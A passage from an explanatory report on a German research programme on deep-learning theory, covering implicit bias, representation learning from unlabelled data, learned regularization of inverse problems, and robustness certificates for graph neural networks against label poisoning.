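The paper also tests larger networks. The basic network had three layers of 200 neurons and learned from 5,000 images of either handwritten digits or everyday objects. The researchers trained it repeatedly from the same starting weights, using different step sizes. The final curvature and the sum of absolute weights hardly changed below a critical step size, but above it the curvature fell and the sum rose. The same pattern appeared in other designs, including a transformer for images.

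The effect on generalization was less regular. For the digits, the test error was lowest at a medium step size, where the two biases balance. One experiment on the object images showed a weaker version of this pattern, and another, with a different loss, did not show it. Other studies have found little connection between flatness and generalization, and in some, the sharper solutions did better. These findings weaken the explanation Chemnitz and colleagues suggest. Their theorems show which solutions training can reach, but not that those solutions generalize well.

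### Learning from unlabelled data

All the results so far are for supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer. Many current systems learn first from huge amounts of unlabelled data and then from a small labelled set. Debarghya Ghoshdastidar's project in the programme was about this kind of learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) reports the project's results together with related work.

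Their most exact result concerns a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a noisy input, compresses it to $k$ numbers and tries to reconstruct the clean original. They derive a formula for its test error with two main parts. One falls as $k$ grows, because the network discards less information. The other rises with $k$, because the network also fits more of the noise, and it contains the factor

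$$\frac{c}{c-1}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{numbers per example}}{\text{number of examples}} .$$

The factor is 2 when $c = 2$ but 11 when $c = 1.1$, so the error rises steeply when the two quantities are nearly equal. A shortcut that carries the input past the compression greatly reduces this rise, which may help explain why engineers build such shortcuts into image networks. The formula holds for networks without nonlinear functions, for Gaussian noise, and for data that vary in only a few directions.

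They also analyse an autoencoder for data that fall into groups. Ordinary linear autoencoders find the main direction of the whole data set, which can differ from the main direction within every group. In a well-known data set on penguins, for instance, a trend across all the birds hides the trends within the three species. Their "tensorized" version trains one autoencoder per group and learns the grouping at the same time. They prove, again for linear networks, that at the optimum each example belongs to exactly one group and each autoencoder finds the main directions of its own group.

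A third set of results covers methods that train a network to give similar descriptions of two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. For one of these methods, called Barlow Twins, Esser and colleagues prove that a very wide network behaves almost like a kernel model, an older type of model with an exact formula for its solution. The relevant change during training shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ hidden neurons, so a network a hundred times as wide deviates about a tenth as much. The proof assumes a single hidden layer, infinitely small training steps and a favourable starting point. Ghoshdastidar's group also found a counterexample to the assumption in earlier work that such an equivalence always holds. With one simple loss, the network's output grows without limit after a fairly small number of steps.

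They also have upper limits on the error in later tasks. For a seven-layer network trained on small photographs from ten classes, the measured classification loss was about 1.7, while the limits ranged from 3.3 to 5.0, depending on a setting of the training method. In the hardest setting, the limit was 4.6, compared with 12.6 for an earlier one. This is clear progress, but giving all ten classes equal probability achieves a loss of 2.3, so the limits are still too loose to guarantee that the network has learned anything useful for the task.

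Esser and colleagues call the theory "still in a nascent stage". They have no matching lower limits on the error, so nobody can tell how close existing methods are to the best possible. It is also unknown whether deep networks, or the attention mechanism in transformers, have a provable advantage over kernel models in learning from unlabelled data. Their toy example reproduces the sharp improvement that comes with more unlabelled data, but they have no theory to explain it.

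### The data and the path of training

The random-label case gives some support to Marius Kloft's hypothesis that the explanation for generalization lies in the structure of the data. The same network, trained the same way, generalizes from real labels but not from random ones, so any explanation must take the data into account. The two-weight example is similar, since its sparse solution was right only if the truth was sparse. According to the programme's project list, Kloft planned to concentrate on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and his error bounds were to connect a trained network's weights with its inputs.

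Implicit-bias theorems usually describe the network at the end of training. Ingo Steinwart is looking for a good guarantee at any point during training, which could be easier to prove and would still be useful because engineers often stop training early. He planned to study methods close to those in practical use, with kernel models as his main tool. These aims come from the original proposals and aren't evidence that either approach works.

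### Do the results apply to real networks?

The researchers largely concede that their theorems are about models far simpler than the ones people use. Chemnitz and colleagues call their setting "a vast simplification of real machine learning applications", which use more advanced training methods and change the step size during training. They argue that many of the concepts still apply in more complex settings, and that one can realistically give a full proof only after isolating a single aspect of the problem. Esser and colleagues acknowledge that kernel models are inaccurate for networks of ordinary width and for transformers.

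The reply is strongest for the stability condition, which comes from a calculation with a single weight but predicted a measurable feature of much larger networks. In the Munich experiments, the critical step size was close to 2 divided by the largest curvature reached when the network is trained with very small steps. But this feature concerns how training behaves, and none of these results gives a useful guarantee of how well a large network will do on new data, which was the original question. Rauhut, whose own theorems are among the clearest in this area, describes the understanding of implicit bias in deep learning as "widely open".

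## What has it shown about robustness and explainability?

For inverse problems, some of the programme's researchers used models simple enough to solve by hand, which let them prove fairly complete statements about robustness. The clearest example is *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Burger, Kabri et al., 2025), which Kutyniok wrote with four colleagues, probably for the programme's 2026 book. It examines whether a method that learns from examples can reconstruct an image stably from noisy measurements. All five researchers appear in the programme's project list, in two projects that Martin Burger co-leads.

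### Why noise is a problem

The model is

$$y = Ax + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the unknown image, $A$ the measuring process, $y$ the measurements and $\varepsilon$ the noise. The process is linear, so the measurements of two images added together are the sum of their separate measurements. Mathematicians can split such a process into independent components. Each component is a pattern in the image, and $A$ multiplies the strength of that pattern by a fixed number $s$, its singular value. Coarse patterns usually have large singular values and fine details small ones.

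One can recover the strength of a pattern by dividing its measurement by $s$, but this also divides the noise by $s$. If $s = 0.1$, the noise becomes ten times as large, and if $s = 0.001$, a thousand times. For images treated as continuous functions, the singular values typically fall toward zero, so there is no limit to how much plain inversion can magnify the noise.

### A filter that learns from data

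Instead of dividing by $s$, one can multiply each measured component by some number $g$ and let training choose it. Let $P$ be the average energy (squared strength) of the pattern in the training images and $D$ the average energy of the noise. The expected squared error for this component is then

$$(1-sg)^2P + g^2D .$$

The first term is the part of the signal that the filter loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. The error is smallest for

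$$g = \frac{sP}{sPs + D} .$$

With $s = 0.1$, $P = 1$ and $D = 0.01$, plain inversion ($g = 10$) loses no signal but raises the noise energy from 0.01 to 1, so the expected squared error is 1. Discarding the component ($g = 0$) removes all the noise but also the whole signal, which again gives an error of 1. The learned filter uses $g = 5$. It halves the signal's amplitude, which contributes 0.25 to the error, and lets through noise with an energy of 0.25, for a total error of 0.5.

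Signal engineers already know this formula as the Wiener filter. It resembles Tikhonov regularization, a classical method with $g = s/(s^2+\alpha)$, in which someone has to choose a single $\alpha$ for all components. The learned filter replaces $\alpha$ with each component's noise-to-signal ratio, $D/P$.

Many recent reconstruction methods plug a denoiser into a classical algorithm. The denoiser is trained only to remove artificial noise added to clean images, without any measurements. Burger and colleagues show that in their linear model this approach gives exactly the learned filter if the artificial noise has the same energy in each component as the real measurement noise.

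### How fast the error shrinks

Regularization should at least give the right image as the noise disappears, and Burger and Kabri had proved in earlier work that the learned filter does this. They define the noise level $\delta$ so that $\delta^2$ is the largest noise energy in any component. As $\delta$ approaches zero, so does the expected squared error, even for the worst noise distribution at that level. This error excludes patterns that leave no trace in the measurements, which the filter does not recover.

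The theorem's two main conditions are that every pattern occurs in the training data and that, for fine details, $D$ is at least some fixed fraction of $sP$. The second condition keeps $g$ below a fixed limit, so a small change in the measurements can cause only a proportionally small change in the image. Burger's project with Michael Möller set out to establish this guarantee for neural networks.

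The new chapter adds the speed. Number the components from coarse to fine as $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and suppose that the signal energy $P$ falls at least as fast as $n^{-a}$, with $a > 1$. Suppose also that the noise energy after plain inversion, $D/s^2$, grows no faster than $\delta^2 n^b$, with $b > -1$. Then the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$\delta^{\,2(a-1)/(a+b)} .$$

A large $a$ means the training images are smooth, and a large $b$ means the problem strongly magnifies noise in fine details. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the exponent is $2/3$, so reducing the noise 1,000-fold lowers the error bound 100-fold. With smoother images ($a = 3$), the exponent is 1 and the bound falls 1,000-fold.

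The proof compares the learned filter with the two options from the example. In every component, the filter's error is at most $D/s^2$, the error of plain inversion, and at most $P$, the error of discarding the component. Burger and colleagues apply the first bound to the coarsest $N$ components and the second to the rest, then choose the $N$ that minimizes the total.

The result also depends on whether the training images resemble the image being reconstructed. The same rate holds for a single image if its fine details fade at least as fast as those in the training data. For a rougher image, the error may shrink more slowly. In the example above, suppose the new image has an energy of 4 in the component instead of 1. The filter still uses $g = 5$, and the error rises to 1.25, above the error of 1 from plain inversion.

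### Training against the worst case

So far the noise has been random. Adversarial training instead minimizes the filter's average error when each training image has the worst perturbation of size at most $\delta$.

Burger and colleagues study two versions. If $\delta$ limits the total size of the perturbation, they prove that a best filter exists and that its error on the training distribution vanishes as $\delta$ approaches zero, but they have no formula for it. If $\delta$ limits the perturbation in each component separately, they can calculate the filter exactly. Let $m$ be the average absolute strength of a pattern in the training images. What matters is $\delta/s$, the size that the perturbation would have after plain inversion:

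- If $\delta/s$ is at most $m$, the filter keeps the component and inverts it fully, with $g = 1/s$.
- If $\delta/s$ lies between $m$ and $P/m$, the filter damps the component.
- If $\delta/s$ is at least $P/m$, the filter drops the component, with $g = 0$.

For example, suppose a pattern is absent from three quarters of the training images and has strength 2 in the rest. Then $m = 0.5$ and $P = 1$. With $s = 0.1$, the filter keeps the component up to $\delta = 0.05$ and drops it for $\delta = 0.2$ and above. The table compares this with the filter for random noise of the same typical size, for which $D = \delta^2$.

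| Noise size $\delta$ | $g$ for random noise | $g$ from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 0 |

Adversarial training thus more often keeps or drops a whole component instead of damping it, because damping does more harm under attack than under random noise. Damping always loses some signal. Random noise is as likely to make up for this loss as to add to it, but an attacker always picks the sign that adds to it.

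A second theorem shows that as $\delta$ approaches zero, the reconstruction error under the worst perturbation also approaches zero for any other fixed distribution of images with finite average energy, even if the images are unlike the training data. This is because the filter eventually keeps every component that occurs in the training data. Once $\delta/s$ falls below $m$, the filter inverts the component exactly, however strong it is in the new image. Burger and colleagues also show that the total noise passing through the filter approaches zero.

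The theorem seems to require every pattern to occur at least occasionally in the training images, a condition they state for the random-noise filter but not here. By their formula, the filter drops a pattern with $m = 0$ at every noise level, so it could never reconstruct a new image that contains that pattern.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate and guarantees little at a fixed noise level. In the last row of the table, the filter removes the pattern completely, even if the pattern is five times as strong in the new image as in any training image. A doctor whose scanner has a fixed noise level would want to know about this case.

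### Experiments with convolutions

Most practical image networks are convolutional. Burger and colleagues have no theorems for such networks, so they ran two small experiments. In both, they trained a regularizer, a function that should give low values to good images and high values to bad ones. The good images were random ellipses, and the bad ones were images with added noise. The measuring process left the image unchanged, so the regularizer only had to tell clean images from noisy ones.

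The first regularizer had three kernels, of 6×6, 16×16 and 36×36 pixels, to pick up structure at several scales. After training, almost all the larger entries in every kernel lay within an area of about 6×6 pixels. The researchers take this as a sign that small, local kernels suit the task better than a mixture of scales. The kernels' exact appearance depended a lot on the starting values, and changed when all kernels started out constant, for example. Their small effective size seemed not to depend on the starting values.

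The second regularizer had four kernels of 2×2 pixels. Two came to measure horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. A third was nearly constant and penalised the average brightness, and the fourth roughly measured a mixed second derivative. The first two together closely resemble total variation, a classical regularizer that removes noise but allows sharp edges by adding up the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

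Encouragingly, training produced a method that mathematicians had already designed by hand and understand well. However, pictures of ellipses consist mostly of flat areas with sharp edges, and total variation works best on such images. Training on photographs or medical scans with fine textures might well lead to other kernels.

### Two meanings of "explainable"

Burger and colleagues call an architecture explainable if it is simple enough to analyse mathematically, including in the limit of infinitely many components. The learned filter meets this standard. In the first example, it halves the pattern because the noise after inversion has as much energy as the signal. Anyone can check this from three numbers.

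People who ask for explainable AI usually want to know why a large network made a particular decision, for example why it classified a shadow on an X-ray as a tumour. The chapter has no method for answering this, such as scores for individual pixels. Its results explain how a whole class of simple models behaves, and they don't carry over to a network with millions of weights. Even for the filter, the patterns often extend across the whole image, so a radiologist might not find the explanation very helpful.

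The theorems also cover only linear filters that treat each component separately, and they assume that the measuring process is known. They use the true averages $P$ and $D$, as if there were unlimited training examples, so they do not address how well a filter generalises from a finite sample. The researchers extend the convergence results to frames, which are more flexible sets of patterns that include wavelets, but there the formula minimises only an upper limit on the error.

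Burger and colleagues are doubtful about large networks that turn measurements directly into images. The problem itself requires such a network to magnify small differences strongly, and the usual theory then predicts an unreasonably large generalization error. They also think the theory behind the newer methods based on diffusion models is largely missing.

### Certificates for graph neural networks

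Certification is a different approach to robustness. It checks whether an attack within stated limits can change a given prediction, without requiring a full understanding of the model, which may be too complicated for that. Stephan Günnemann's project applies this to graph neural networks. The idea is older than the programme, since *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) already contained the first certificate against changes to a graph's connections. The DFG's *Provable Robustness Certification of Graph Neural Networks* dates the project from 2021 to 2025 and lists several extensions as aims, including certificates for many predictions at once and for models that predict a number, such as the energy of a molecule.

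In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who changes some of the labels in a network's training data. They found that a single false label could reduce the accuracy of a common graph network by 50% on a well-known data set of friendships in a karate club. Debarghya Ghoshdastidar, who leads the programme's project on unlabelled data, is one of the four authors.

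Such attacks are hard to rule out because every changed label leads to a new training run with a different result. The researchers avoid this by studying very wide networks, which behave like kernel models. A set of equations then determines the result of training, so they can write the attacker's choice of labels and the resulting training as one optimisation problem. A solver looks for the most damaging choice. If even that choice leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a working attack.

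They tested this on scientific papers linked by citations, where the model had to assign each paper to one of two topics. It learned from 20 labelled papers, so an attacker who could change 5% of the labels could change one. The best graph network, APPNP, reached a certified accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that it classified 79.1% of the other papers correctly and no single false label could have changed those answers. Another graph network, GraphSAGE, reached 52.8%, and an ordinary network that ignored the citations reached only 22.7%. The graph networks ranked differently on other data sets, so this result doesn't show that APPNP is generally the safest choice.

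These figures are for an attacker who can pick a different label for each paper under attack. In practice, an attacker usually has to choose one set of false labels for the whole training run. With four false labels out of 20, the first method could not certify any prediction. When the attacker had to use the same four against all test papers, more than 40% of predictions were certain to stay the same for each graph network shown, although this count includes wrong predictions. A second false label lowered the share by about 26 percentage points for two of the networks, but a fifth lowered it by only 0.8 points. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why the share levels off.

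The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks and hold with high probability for sufficiently wide ones. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the calculation also becomes too slow beyond roughly 100 to 200 training labels. Their method works for networks of any width. It divides the labels into groups, trains a separate network on each and lets the networks vote. Each false label can affect only one network, so if 50 of 80 networks vote for one topic and no other topic gets more than 9 votes, 20 false labels cannot change the outcome.

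However, each network then has very few labels to learn from. On the full version of the citation data, with seven topics, simple voting among 80 networks was right only about 40% of the time, compared with about 79% for one network trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues therefore had each network guess additional labels, first by passing the known ones along the citations and then from its own most confident predictions. This typically brought accuracy back to 70–80% without weakening the guarantee, because each network still uses only the known labels in its own group. The guesses depend on linked papers usually having the same topic, so the method suits graphs in which neighbours are alike.

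Neither of these papers names the priority programme, but both acknowledge DFG grant GU 1409/4-1, which is very probably Günnemann's grant from the programme. His entry in the DFG's database, *Professor Dr. Stephan Günnemann*, lists only two projects, and the 2019 paper on graph certificates acknowledges the other under a different number.

### Unfamiliar inputs and a foundation model

Matthias Hein's DFG project, *Towards everywhere reliable classification*, treats adversarial perturbations and unfamiliar inputs together. He argues that this requires going beyond standard adversarial training, which prepares a model only for the attacks used in training.

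Work from his group connects the two problems. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) point out that training can teach a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images, but an attacker can then alter such an image slightly and make the network confident again. They broke two published defences with better attacks, which is a good reason to want defences with provable guarantees.

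Hein's group has also taken the programme's work to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) studies CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, and reports that versions trained to resist adversarial perturbations can also be better at judging how similar two pictures look to people. The paper acknowledges Hein's grant from the priority programme, along with several other funders. Its evidence is experimental, so unlike the graph certificates, it can't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.
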